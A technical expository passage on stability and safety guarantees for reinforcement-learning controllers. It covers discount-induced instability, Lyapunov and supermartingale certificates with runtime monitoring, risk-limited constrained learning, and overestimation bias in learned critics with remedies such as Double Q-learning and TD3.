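Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, studied how the discount factor affects stability. An example of theirs has a single number x as its state and follows the rule

x′ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u².

The state x doubles at every step when the action u is zero. The agent's cost increases with both the state's distance from zero and the size of the action. The optimal value is px², where p is the positive solution of γp² + (1 − 5γ)p − 1 = 0, and the optimal action moves the state to x′ = 2x/(1 + γp).

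| γ | Optimal value | Next state | Immediate cost | (1 − γ) × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.84x² | 1.08x | 1.85x² | 1.99x² |
| 1/3 | 3x² | x | 2x² | 2x² |
| 0.5 | 3.56x² | 0.72x | 2.64x² | 1.78x² |
| 0.9 | 4.16x² | 0.42x | 3.49x² | 0.42x² |
| 1 | 4.24x² | 0.38x | 3.62x² | 0 |

At γ = 0.3, the state grows by 8 percent per step and is ten times as large after 30 steps. The value is exact and the policy is optimal, so a critic that had learned this value would have zero TD error at every state even though the system diverges. The system is stable only for γ above 1/3.

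The agent lets the state grow because effort is penalized immediately, while the resulting growth is penalized over later steps, at weights of 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027. This reduces its total penalty very little. The policy u = −1.1x, which shrinks the state by 10 percent a step, has a value of 2.92x², less than 3 percent above the optimum. A critic with an error of 3 percent could not distinguish this stable policy from the optimal one, under which the state diverges.

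*Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller difference in a linear system with two state variables. The optimal policy is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, yet the paper constructs stabilising policies whose discounted cost is less than 0.1 percent higher from the starting state it examines. Below 0.02 the optimal policy is stable, because this system settles if left alone and an agent with such a low γ barely acts on it. Raising γ from a very low value can therefore make a system unstable before it becomes stable again.

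De Brusse and colleagues also explain that, in linear systems with quadratic costs, the discounted value is a Lyapunov function for an imaginary copy of the system in which the state is multiplied by an extra factor of √γ at each step. At γ = 0.3 this factor is 0.55. In the scalar example, the copy's state is therefore multiplied by 0.55 × 1.08 = 0.59 at each step, so the copy settles while the real system diverges.

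### Proving stability without the exact solution

For most systems nobody can solve the Bellman equation exactly, so theorists look for conditions that are easier to check. In *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016) assumed that the cost grows with distance from the target and proved that the optimal policy is stable if the value never exceeds C times the smallest possible immediate cost, for some C below 1/(1 − γ). An engineer can apply this test using an upper bound on the value, without knowing the optimal policy. In the scalar example, the smallest possible immediate cost is x², the cost of not pushing, and the test succeeds for γ above 0.75.

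A sharper version of the test compares the value with the cost of the action that the policy actually takes. In the scalar example, it proves stability for γ down to 1/3. But it can still miss stable systems. Gaitsgory and colleagues give an example with two state variables that is stable for γ above about 0.311. The sharper test proves this only above about 0.334, and the simpler test only above about 0.846. Just below 0.334, the exact value rises on steps from some states even though the system settles, so a rising value doesn't prove instability.

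The gap is much wider in an example from de Brusse and colleagues, where the sharper test works only when γ is at least 0.97, although the system is stable for every γ above 0.12. They proved that the optimal policy of a linear system with quadratic costs is stable if and only if adding some quadratic term to a multiple of the value function gives a Lyapunov function. The added term may be negative in places. For a known linear system, computing eigenvalues is a more direct way to check stability, but the result suggests keeping a learned critic and learning a correction to it.

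Postoyan and colleagues proved a form of stability for general nonlinear systems, under assumptions about how well the agent can control the system and how well the cost reveals the state. For any bounded region of starting states and any neighbourhood of the target, the optimal policy brings the system into that neighbourhood if γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the system.

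All these results concern optimal policies, which training only approximates. Gaitsgory and colleagues also cover policies whose action at state x is worse than the best one by at most δJ(x), measured with the exact value. The system is still stable if δ is below 1/C − (1 − γ). For the scalar system at γ = 0.9, the limit is 14 percent of the value. The value goes to zero at the target, so the permitted error does too, but a neural network's error usually doesn't. If there is also a constant error, the theorem guarantees only that the system reaches a neighbourhood of the target and stays there, which control theorists call practical stability.

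Designers can also choose a cost for which discounting does not threaten stability. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a control Lyapunov function L, which some known controller can reduce by at least a fraction λ at every step. The cost at each step is L(x), plus a penalty if L falls by less than that fraction. The known controller avoids the penalty, so the optimal value J(x) is at most L(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). The immediate cost is at least L(x), and therefore at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J(x), which always exceeds (1 − γ)J(x). The optimal value therefore falls by at least the fraction λ per step, whatever the discount factor γ.

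This cost contains no penalty for effort, which is what made divergence optimal in the scalar example. The rewards that Olkin and colleagues use in practice do include one, and the corresponding theorem again requires a condition on γ. They trained a policy to push a mass along a line, and its runs from 2,000 sampled starting states stayed within the theoretical bound. They also trained a policy that makes a Unitree G1 humanoid robot walk. The theorems assume that the optimal policy exists and that an engineer has supplied the certificate L before training.

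### Correcting a trained critic

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, start from the critic that reinforcement learning has already produced. They change the classical method in two ways. They add a correction, which they call a residual, to the value function, and they no longer require the sum to fall at every single step. Instead, for some number of steps M, a function V must satisfy

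(1/M)·[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀),

where the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. If this holds, V must be lower than V(x₀) at one of the next M states at least, because otherwise the left side could not be smaller. Applying the condition again from that state gives another drop, and so on. V may rise in between, but it keeps reaching new lows at most M steps apart, and under the theorem's continuity assumptions the system settles.

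They first apply the classical theorem, from Postoyan and colleagues, to the scalar system. The theorem adds a quadratic residual and certifies stability for γ above 0.809, which is far above the true threshold because the inequalities are loose. The bound is tightest here when the residual is almost zero. In that case, the proof uses only the x² term of the agent's cost and replaces the discounted value with the undiscounted value, 4.24x². The exact value function is itself a Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3.

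Long and colleagues report a bound of 0.623 with two steps and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, and the bound approaches 1/3 with more steps. However, in the theorem behind these figures, as printed, one auxiliary matrix has the opposite sign from the one the proof needs, so the conditions let it grow without limit. With all the weight on the second step, the conditions would certify stability for every γ above zero, including 0.3, where the state diverges. The reported bounds are still correct for this example because they lie above 1/3, but they are weak evidence for the method. The general argument about repeated drops does not depend on this theorem.

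For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues train two small networks while leaving the policy and its critic unchanged. One supplies the residual and the other chooses the weights for each state. They run the policy for M steps from many sampled states, and training penalises both networks wherever the weighted average fails to drop by at least 2 percent. The function they test is

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²,

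where J is the critic, φ the residual network and β a small constant. The absolute values and the last term make V positive away from the target even if the critic is wrong. A successful check is therefore evidence about the sum, and shows little about how accurate the critic is.

They applied this to policies from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD-MPC. PPO and SAC are widely used actor-critic methods, and TD-MPC also plans ahead with a learned model. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum and to swing up a pole on a cart. The pendulum's motor has only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so the agent has to swing back and forth to build up speed, which makes it hard to find a function that falls at every step.

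| System | Policy | Region | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | All angles, speeds up to 8, except a ball of radius 0.05 around the target | Condition held at all 10,000 sampled states (M = 15) |
| Cart-pole swing-up | SAC, TD-MPC | Full state space, except a ball of radius 0.5 around the target | Condition held at all 1,000,000 sampled states (M = 20) |
| Pendulum with a strong motor, path tracking, planar quadrotor | Small controllers trained together with the certificate | A level set of V within a fixed box | Formal proof (M = 1, 2 or 3) |

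None of the entries for reinforcement learning policies is a formal proof. If the test states were independent draws, 10,000 successes show with 95 percent confidence that the condition fails at fewer than about 0.03 percent of states, and the million successes lower that bound to about 0.0003 percent. PPO is missing from the second row because its policy failed to stabilise the cart-pole from some starting states. The check also doesn't cover what happens inside the excluded balls, which matters because, as Long and colleagues note, trained policies often come to rest near the target instead of on it.

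The formal proofs concern much easier problems. The controllers have two or four layers of eight units, the equations of motion are known, and the pendulum's motor has about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. Going from one step to three roughly doubled the area of the pendulum's certified region, from 42.9 to 89.6, but enlarged the other two regions by only about 10 percent. Verification also took longer, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state. A later paper, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026), uses networks that are positive away from the target by construction, so the verifier only has to prove the decrease. Its systems are again a pendulum and path tracking with known dynamics, and it also excludes a small neighbourhood of the target, so the result is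 practical stability.

### Learning a Lyapunov function during training

Other methods learn a Lyapunov function L while the policy is still changing. Whether L falls depends on the policy, but most stored experience comes from older policies. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by giving L the action as a second input, as in a Q-function. For each stored step, they compare L at the old state and action with L at the next state and the action the current policy would take there, so old data still provide information about the current policy. The algorithm adds a penalty to the policy's training objective wherever L fails to fall by a set amount.

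On a standard pendulum task, with ten random seeds, their version of SAC reached the highest reward in the fewest steps among five algorithms. Its Lyapunov function also had the fewest violations along the simulated runs, but there were still some. They also added the same function to PPO for a simulated quadrotor that has to follow a trajectory. The function is separate from the critic, so the designer doesn't have to turn the reward into a cost function that is zero at the target. But the penalty only encourages stability, and counting violations on simulated runs can't rule out violations elsewhere.

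Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, use the critic itself as the Lyapunov function. Their agent aims to stabilise the system in every learning episode, not only after training, and they demonstrated it on a simulated mobile robot. Most certificates do not guarantee stability during learning. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026) analyses how approximation errors affect Lyapunov certificates, but its own certificates apply only to a fixed policy, and it leaves updates and exploration to further analysis.

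Sampling can also yield a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require L to fall on average rather than at every state. If it falls by a sufficient margin on average over M runs of T steps, then under their assumptions the expected squared distance from the target goes to zero, with a probability that rises with M and T. A training algorithm they based on this result brought a cart-pole to rest, while a standard algorithm with the same amount of data per update left the pole swinging and the cart off target. Han and colleagues stress that cumulative cost cannot show whether a system is stable, which agrees with the scalar example.

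The guarantee needs far more data than the experiment used. Each training update used 20 runs of 250 steps and required a margin of 0.0001. With the other constants that Han and colleagues list, a system that only just meets this margin would need runs of at least 150,000 steps before the theorem applies, and more than 90 billion such runs for 95 percent confidence. A larger measured drop would reduce both the length and the number of runs, and the number would fall with the square of the drop. The theorem shows that finite data can in principle be enough, but the successful cart-pole runs are ordinary simulation evidence.

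### Settling after passing through a forbidden state

A stable system can still be unsafe. Kushwaha and Biron count a system as safe only if it never enters an unsafe set, and a stable system can pass through one on its way to the target. In the scalar system at γ = 1, the value function is as good as it can be. From x = 1, the state moves to 0.38, then 0.15, then 0.06, and the value falls at each step by exactly that step's cost. But if states between 0.3 and 0.5 are forbidden, the agent enters the forbidden zone on its first move. The value still drops from 4.24 to 0.62 on that move because the cost function has no term for the zone.

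A classical Lyapunov function gives some protection, because a system that starts inside one of its level sets stays inside it. From x = 1, the scalar system stays between −1 and 1, so it is safe if all forbidden states lie outside that range. An engineer can use this argument whenever some level set contains all the starting states and no forbidden ones. The argument fails for this value function if a forbidden zone lies between the start and the target, because every level set that contains the start also contains the zone.

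The multi-step condition doesn't provide even this protection. Long and colleagues point out that their certified set is no longer forward-invariant, so a run can leave it before returning and settling. Their two-step pendulum certificate uses weights of 0.4 and 1.6, which allow V to rise almost fivefold on the first step if it is low enough on the second. With three steps, the first weight is 0.3 and the permitted rise is almost tenfold. This freedom makes it possible to certify a pendulum that has to swing away from its target to gather speed, but for a robot arm next to a person, it could allow the movement that the certificate was supposed to exclude.

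## What can a value function guarantee when outcomes are random?

A barrier function proves that an agent never fails, but such a proof is often impossible when outcomes are random. If gusts can push a drone sideways by any distance, no position guarantees that it will miss the wall. An engineer can still try to prove that the probability of failure is small. One value function gives that probability directly, with no threshold or penalty to tune.

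### The probability of failure as a value

Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters an unsafe state and no other cost, and nothing is discounted. A run then costs 1 if the agent ever fails and 0 otherwise. The average of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1, so the expected cost from state x under a fixed policy is exactly the probability F(x) of ever failing from there. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proves this and derives the Bellman equation. At unsafe states F(x) = 1, and at all other states

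F(x) = E[F(x′)].

For the coin-tosser in the corridor, F is 1 on the slope, 3/4 in cell 2, 1/2 in cell 3, 1/4 in cell 4 and 0 at the exit. In each level cell, F is the average of its values in the two neighbouring cells, as the equation requires.

Xue points out that the equation has other solutions. At the exit, where the agent stays for good, it reduces to F(5) = F(5), so F(5) could be any number. If F(5) is 1, the equation gives 1 in every cell, which is far too pessimistic but harmless. If F(5) is −1, cells 2, 3 and 4 get 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Cell 3 then looks free of risk, although half of the runs from it end in the pit. A critic with these values would have an average TD error of zero in every cell.

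### A bound from a one-step condition

An engineer who cannot compute F can look for a function that is nowhere smaller. A supermartingale certificate for a fixed policy is a function v with three properties:

- v(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- v(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
- E[v(x′)] ≤ v(x) at every other state.

The name comes from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value.

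Suppose v is 0.01 at the start, and treat a run as over once the agent fails, so that v stays at the value it had then. Since v never rises in expectation, its average over all possible runs is still at most 0.01 after t steps. Each run that has failed by then has a v of at least 1, and the others have at least 0. So at most 1 percent of runs can have failed. This holds for every t, which gives

P(ever failing from x₀) ≤ v(x₀).

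The bound is a case of Ville's inequality. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, a gambler who enters a fair game with 1 euro and cannot borrow has at most a 5 percent chance of ever holding 20 euros. The ban on borrowing corresponds to the condition that v is non-negative. The false solution with −1 at the exit violates this condition.

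Xue also proved the converse. If the probability of failure from some starting state is at most 1 percent, a certificate for 1 percent exists, because F itself meets all three conditions. Every other certificate lies at or above F, so F gives the tightest bound.

A bound for all time is useful only if the danger eventually fades, for instance because the agent reaches a state where it can safely stay. An agent that fails with a constant probability of 1 in 10,000 per step will eventually fail, so its F is 1 everywhere. For a run of N steps, the engineer can let v rise by up to c per step in expectation, and the same argument then gives the bound v(x₀) + cN. If v is 0 before failure and 1 after it, c is 0.0001 for this agent. The bound is then 10 percent over 1,000 steps, close to the true 9.5 percent, but it reaches 100 percent over 10,000 steps and is no longer useful.

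The term cN also shows how approximation errors add up. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 percent over 10,000 steps, the engineer must show that the expected rise in v is never more than one millionth per step. A trained network can meet this requirement only if its v falls by some margin.

### Certificates trained as neural networks

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, trained networks to have this margin. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, must fall by at least a fixed ε per step in expectation until the agent reaches its target. A non-negative function cannot keep falling this way forever, so the certificate covers reaching the target as well as avoiding unsafe states. To certify a 90 percent chance of doing both, the function must be at most 1 at every starting state and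 at least 10 at every unsafe state. Dividing the function by 10 gives the scale used above.

Training alternates between a learner, which adjusts the policy and the certificate, and a verifier, which checks the certificate on a grid of states. At each grid point, the verifier requires an extra decrease large enough to cover any change in the functions between neighbouring points. If the check fails at a state, the learner trains on that state and tries again. On a pendulum with random disturbances, the method proved a probability of at least 92.1 percent that the agent reaches its target without entering an unsafe state. The bounds were 93.3 percent for a simple system with two state variables and 90.4 percent for steering past two obstacles. These bounds are proved for the modelled systems, whereas the probability in Han and colleagues' stability guarantee depends on how many runs they sampled.

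Higher probability bounds require steeper certificates. For a bound of 99.9999 percent, the certificate has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, so the verifier needs a very fine grid. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, therefore train the logarithm of the certificate, which has to rise only from 0 to about 14. They also compute tighter limits on how fast the networks' outputs can change. With both improvements, they proved the 99.9999 percent bound for all four of their tasks with two state variables, taking a little over two minutes on average for the pendulum.

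The method becomes much harder to apply as the number of state variables grows, because a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 100 million for four. Badings and colleagues reached 99.9999 percent on one system with three variables, but only 99.99 percent on another. With four variables, they reached 99.99 percent within 90 minutes for five of ten random seeds. The verifier also needs the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances.

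If the real disturbances differ from the model, the proved percentage may no longer hold. Giacobbe and colleagues built a monitor that checks the certificate after deployment. The certificate requires v to fall only on average, so a single rise doesn't show that it has failed. The monitor therefore places simulated bets that v will rise. While the certificate is valid, these bets cannot gain in expectation, and by Ville's inequality the monitor's wealth has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, the level that triggers the alarm. In one test, the researchers weakened a controller by 5 percent, which violated the certificate's condition at every step, but each version of the monitor sounded the alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20 percent, every version sounded the alarm in all 50 runs, typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations.

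### Using the critic itself

All of these certificates are separate from the critic that trained the policy. Žikelić and colleagues first trained each policy with PPO, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states, and then trained another network as the certificate. When they cut the PPO training short and kept the resulting policies fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When they instead trained each policy further together with its certificate, they found certificates for two of the tasks.

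*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) derives the certificate from a value function. In the simplest case, the agent must keep returning to a target and receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends there, so its value V^π is at most 1/(1 − γ). Away from the target, each step brings the next reward closer, so on average V^π rises and the difference 1/(1 − γ) − V^π falls. Abate and colleagues proved that this difference is a valid certificate if the policy returns with probability 1 and the expected time to do so is bounded. They extended the result to rules such as "reach b and never enter h", using two reward designs. One requires knowing which sets of states the policy never leaves. The other requires only the rule, but it discounts only in states with a non-zero reward.

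They tested the theorem on a 20-by-20 grid with slippery floors, where the agent moves in its chosen direction two thirds of the time and sideways otherwise. For each of eight rules, they computed the exact values of two policies, one that obeys the rule with probability 1 and one that obeys it less reliably. The check accepted the first policy and rejected the second every time, even when the second obeyed its rule 83 percent of the time. They have not yet tried a learned critic, whose errors could make the check fail for a good policy. But they note that a passed check is valid wherever the function came from, so an engineer can test a learned critic first without risking a false guarantee.

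### Which way the errors point

The certificates of Abate and colleagues concern success with probability 1, but the same subtraction can bound a failure probability. In the corridor, where the only reward is 1 for entering the exit, take one minus the coin-tosser's discounted value:

| Coin-tosser, γ = 0.9 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of ending in the pit | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
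| One minus the discounted value of reaching the exit | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Discounted cost of falling into the pit | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The second row, with 1 in the pit and on the slope and 0 at the exit, meets all three conditions for a certificate and overstates the risk in every cell. The third row understates the risk. It is not a certificate, because its value in cell 4 is 0.15 but its expected value one step later is 0.17. Discounting is therefore cautious when the predicted event is a success but dangerous when it is a failure.

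A trained critic's errors work the same way. If a safety critic (one trained to predict failures or costs) overestimates the probability of failure everywhere, its estimate is still a correct upper bound. The error may lead the engineer to reject a good agent, but not to accept a bad one. Overestimating reward has the opposite effect. If a critic's estimate for cell 2 is 0.60 when the true value is 0.17, the supposed bound on failure drops from 83 to 40 percent, below the true probability of 75 percent. Predicting costs is therefore safer if errors tend to be upward, but that isn't guaranteed. An agent that always picks the action with the lowest predicted cost will favour actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

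### What a value of 99 out of 100 can hide

Most critics predict neither failure nor a safe ending. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins without having failed, and has the same probability q of failing at each step. Its value satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − q)V, so V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). With γ = 0.99 this gives:

| Probability of failure per step | Value | Probability of failing within 10,000 steps |
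|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.90 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.02 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.99 | over 99.99% |

An agent with a 63 percent chance of failing within 10,000 steps has a value only 1 percent below that of a perfectly safe agent. To distinguish it from an agent with a 1 percent chance of failing, a critic would have to detect a difference of 0.97 on a scale of 100. The critics that Tan and colleagues trained on CartPole had mean TD errors about that large or larger on the same scale.

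The value is insensitive to the risk of failure because its horizon is short. γ can be treated as the probability that a run continues after each step, so with γ = 0.99 the average run lasts 100 steps. The agent has about a 1 percent chance of failing in that time, so its value is about 1 percent lower than a perfectly safe agent's. With γ = 0.9999, the average run would last 10,000 steps, and the agent's value would be about 5,000, compared with 10,000 for perfect safety. This difference would be easy to see, but the critic would have to learn about events thousands of steps away.

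### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the task. Kushwaha and Biron describe its usual model, the constrained Markov decision process, as an ordinary decision problem with a set of cost functions added. The agent maximises expected reward while keeping costs within limits. Usually, each limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, and a safety critic can estimate this expected total. Žikelić and colleagues consider such methods less suitable where safety is critical, because the methods satisfy constraints only in expectation.

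Suppose two delivery robots each have a limit of 1 on the expected cost per run. The first scratches a door frame on every run, at a cost of 1. The second does no damage in 999 runs out of 1,000 and causes an accident with a cost of 1,000 in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a perfectly accurate critic of expected cost would give them the same value.

If the only cost is a 1 incurred when a run ends in failure, the expected undiscounted cost is the probability of failure, so the limit controls how often failures happen. But the agent can still fail as often as the limit permits. Suppose a safe route earns a reward of 5, and a shortcut earns 10 but ends in a crash 5 percent of the time. With a limit of 0.01, the best policy takes the shortcut on one run in five and crashes on 1 percent of runs.

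The limit usually applies to an average over starting states as well. An agent also meets a limit of 0.01 if it starts in cell 2 of the corridor on only 1 percent of runs and always walks left from there into the pit, but reaches the exit on all other runs. A supermartingale certificate would show the danger in cell 2 because it gives a separate bound for each starting state.

Discounting weakens the limit further. The agent that fails with probability 1 in 10,000 per step has an expected discounted cost of 0.0001/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999), or 0.0099, at γ = 0.99. It satisfies a limit of 0.01 even though it is certain to fail eventually.

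### Predicting the whole distribution

A distributional critic predicts how likely each possible total is, instead of only the average. Its Bellman equation says that the total cost Z from a state has the same distribution as the next cost plus the discounted total from the next state:

Z(x) = c + γZ(x′), in distribution.

An accurate distributional critic would predict a 100 percent chance of a cost of 1 for the first robot. For the second, it would predict a 99.9 percent chance of a cost of 0 and a 0.1 percent chance of a cost of 1,000.

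A designer then has to decide which feature of the distribution to limit. A quantile can be a poor choice because it can miss rare accidents. The 99th percentile of cost is 1 for the first robot and 0 for the second, so a limit on it would favour the robot that causes accidents. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen share of the worst runs. Over the worst 1 percent, it is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second, since a tenth of the second robot's worst runs end in an accident. Over the worst 0.1 percent, the second robot's CVaR is 1,000.

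CVaR is harder to estimate because most runs contribute little to it. If total costs follow a bell curve, estimating the average of the worst 1 percent as precisely as the overall mean takes about 21 times as many runs, and about 140 times as many for the worst 0.1 percent. A rare accident can also be missing from the data. The second robot has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without an accident, and those runs would give a distributional critic no more basis for predicting one than they would give an ordinary critic.

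How the critic stores the distribution also matters. A critic might record 200 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest of which is the cost that 99.75 percent of runs do not exceed. For the second robot, all 200 would be 0, even with unlimited data. Their average would also be 0, while an ordinary critic would learn the correct mean of 1.

CVaR also lacks the simple one-step rule that makes a supermartingale easy to check. Suppose the second robot enters an icy ramp on 1 percent of runs, has an accident there one time in ten, and has no accidents anywhere else. At the start, the worst 1 percent of runs are the ones that reach the ramp, and their average cost, the CVaR, is 100. Once the robot is on the ramp, the worst 1 percent of continuations all end in an accident, so the CVaR rises to 1,000. A plan that met a limit of 200 at the start now exceeds it, even though the plan allowed for reaching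 the ramp. The probability of an accident also rises on the ramp, from 0.1 to 10 percent, but its average over all runs stays at 0.1 percent, and the supermartingale condition checks that average.

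## Why do learned critics overestimate?

A critic that overestimates future reward can make a dangerous state look safe, and common training methods bias critics toward overestimation. Q-learning builds its targets from the highest Q-value in the next state. When the Q-values are imprecise, the highest is usually an overestimate.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose that four actions in some state are each worth exactly 10, and a critic estimates them at 9.4, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.7. The errors average zero, but the maximum, which goes into the target, is 0.7 too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the average size of this excess. Let m actions have the same true value, and let their errors be independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. The m errors divide this interval, which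 is 2e wide, into m + 1 gaps of equal average width. The highest error therefore lies one gap below the top, which on average is at

e − 2e/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1).

With e = 1, the excess is 0.33 for two actions and 0.6 for four, and it approaches 1 as the number of actions grows. It disappears if one action is better than all the others by more than 2e, because that action then has the highest estimate whatever the errors. Thrun and Schwartz expected nearly the full excess in navigation, where several movements often lead to about equally good places, and little of it in games with few good moves. The excess is probably also close to its full size in irrecoverable states, because an agent that can no longer avoid failure often gains little by choosing one action over another.

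Overestimation does not require independent errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if the errors in the value estimates for m equally good actions add up to zero and their mean square is C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. For four actions with C = 1/3, the mean square of the uniform errors above, this minimum is 0.33. They also produced the bias without randomness by fitting polynomials to exact values at a handful of states. Ten actions had identical true values, but each action's polynomial was fitted to a different set of states. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere.

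### How bootstrapping compounds the error

An excess of 0.6 compounds because the inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the preceding state, where another maximum adds its own excess. Suppose every state has four equally good actions and fresh errors with e = 1 enter every update. The bias b then settles where b = γ(b + 0.6), which gives b = 0.6γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the bias is 59.4 on a scale of 100, where a single excess of 0.6 would matter little.

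Under Tan and colleagues' reward of 1 per safe step, perfect safety is worth 100 at this γ, and states from which failure is certain are worth less. Their estimates also rise less, because fewer noisy updates lie between them and the end of the run:

| Steps until certain failure | True value | Bias | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 14.7 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 62.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 37.4 | 100.8 |
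| 300 | 95.1 | 56.5 | 151.6 |

This critic still gives a low value to a state 10 steps from failure, but it values a state 300 steps from failure at far more than perfect safety is worth. With a threshold of 50, it misses failures that are 38 or more steps away, whereas an exact critic misses only those 69 or more steps away.

Raising the threshold would not correct for the overestimates, because their size depends on the actions available. Safe states with four equally good actions would reach 159.4. But on a narrow ledge where only one action avoids a quick fall, the estimate stays at about 100, because the actions differ so much that the maximum nearly always picks the right one. The ledge is safe forever, yet its estimate is lower than that of the state 300 steps from certain failure. An agent offered both would choose the doomed state, and no threshold could classify both correctly.

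These figures assume fresh errors in every update, whereas a real network's errors partly persist and partly get corrected. Thrun and Schwartz still found large biases when they trained a simulated robot with five actions to reach a goal worth a reward of 1. No true value could exceed 1, but in one of their six set-ups the learned values frequently exceeded their targets by 10 or more. Even a small bias can reverse the ordering of values that leads the robot to the goal, because the differences between neighbouring states shrink with distance from it. They calculated that a robot with five actions should fail to learn a path of 60 steps if e is above about 0.0094.

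### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two critics on different experience. One picks the action in the next state, and the other estimates that action's value. If their errors are independent, picking an action because the first critic overestimates it does not make the second more likely to overestimate it. The method can underestimate instead, because the first critic sometimes picks a worse action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.5 and both critics have errors distributed uniformly between -1 and 1, the first critic picks the worse action 28 percent of the time, and the average estimate is 0.86 instead of 1.

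Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced a more cautious version called TD3. It trains the policy to choose actions that one critic rates highly, and puts the lower of the two critics' estimates into the target. For equally good actions, e = 1 and independent critics, the average errors from a single update are:

| Equally good actions | One critic picks and scores | One picks, the other scores | One picks, the lower estimate counts |
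|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0 | −0.02 |

If both critics make identical errors, every column matches the first. How well these remedies work therefore depends on how independent the critics are.

Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues' version for deep networks, uses an older copy of its first critic as the second instead of training another. The original DQN overestimated in all six Atari games for which they show results, and in two of them its score dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns its policies achieved. But Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, since the copy shares most of the original critic's errors.

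Nagarajan and colleagues trained two critics as separate outputs of one network, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Using two separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimation, but the agent played slightly worse overall than with the shared network. When the researchers also gave each separate network its own store of experience, overestimation fell again and performance dropped sharply. Reducing a critic's bias therefore doesn't always improve the policy, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the critic is accurate.

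Actor-critic methods usually have no explicit maximum, but training moves the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, which has a similar effect. In the TD3 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues compared the estimates of an earlier actor-critic method, DDPG, with the average returns of 1,000 runs on two simulated walking tasks, and found clear overestimation in both. They also explain that two critics in such a method are never fully independent, because both learn from the same stored experience and each helps to compute the other's targets.

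### The cost of pessimism

Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation because a policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors spread less. Underestimating is also cautious for a reward critic, but a safety critic would need to use the higher of the two estimates to be cautious.

However, pessimism slows learning. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a fixed rule such as taking the minimum can be too cautious when an algorithm updates its critics many times per step of experience, while milder rules can become unstable with small ensembles. The paper's method adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their average and adjusts that multiple during training. A negative multiple makes the estimate pessimistic. The multiple used in the critics' targets soon became negative, while the one used to train the policy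 stayed neutral or positive. The method outperformed the strongest existing ensemble method on most of 14 control tasks.

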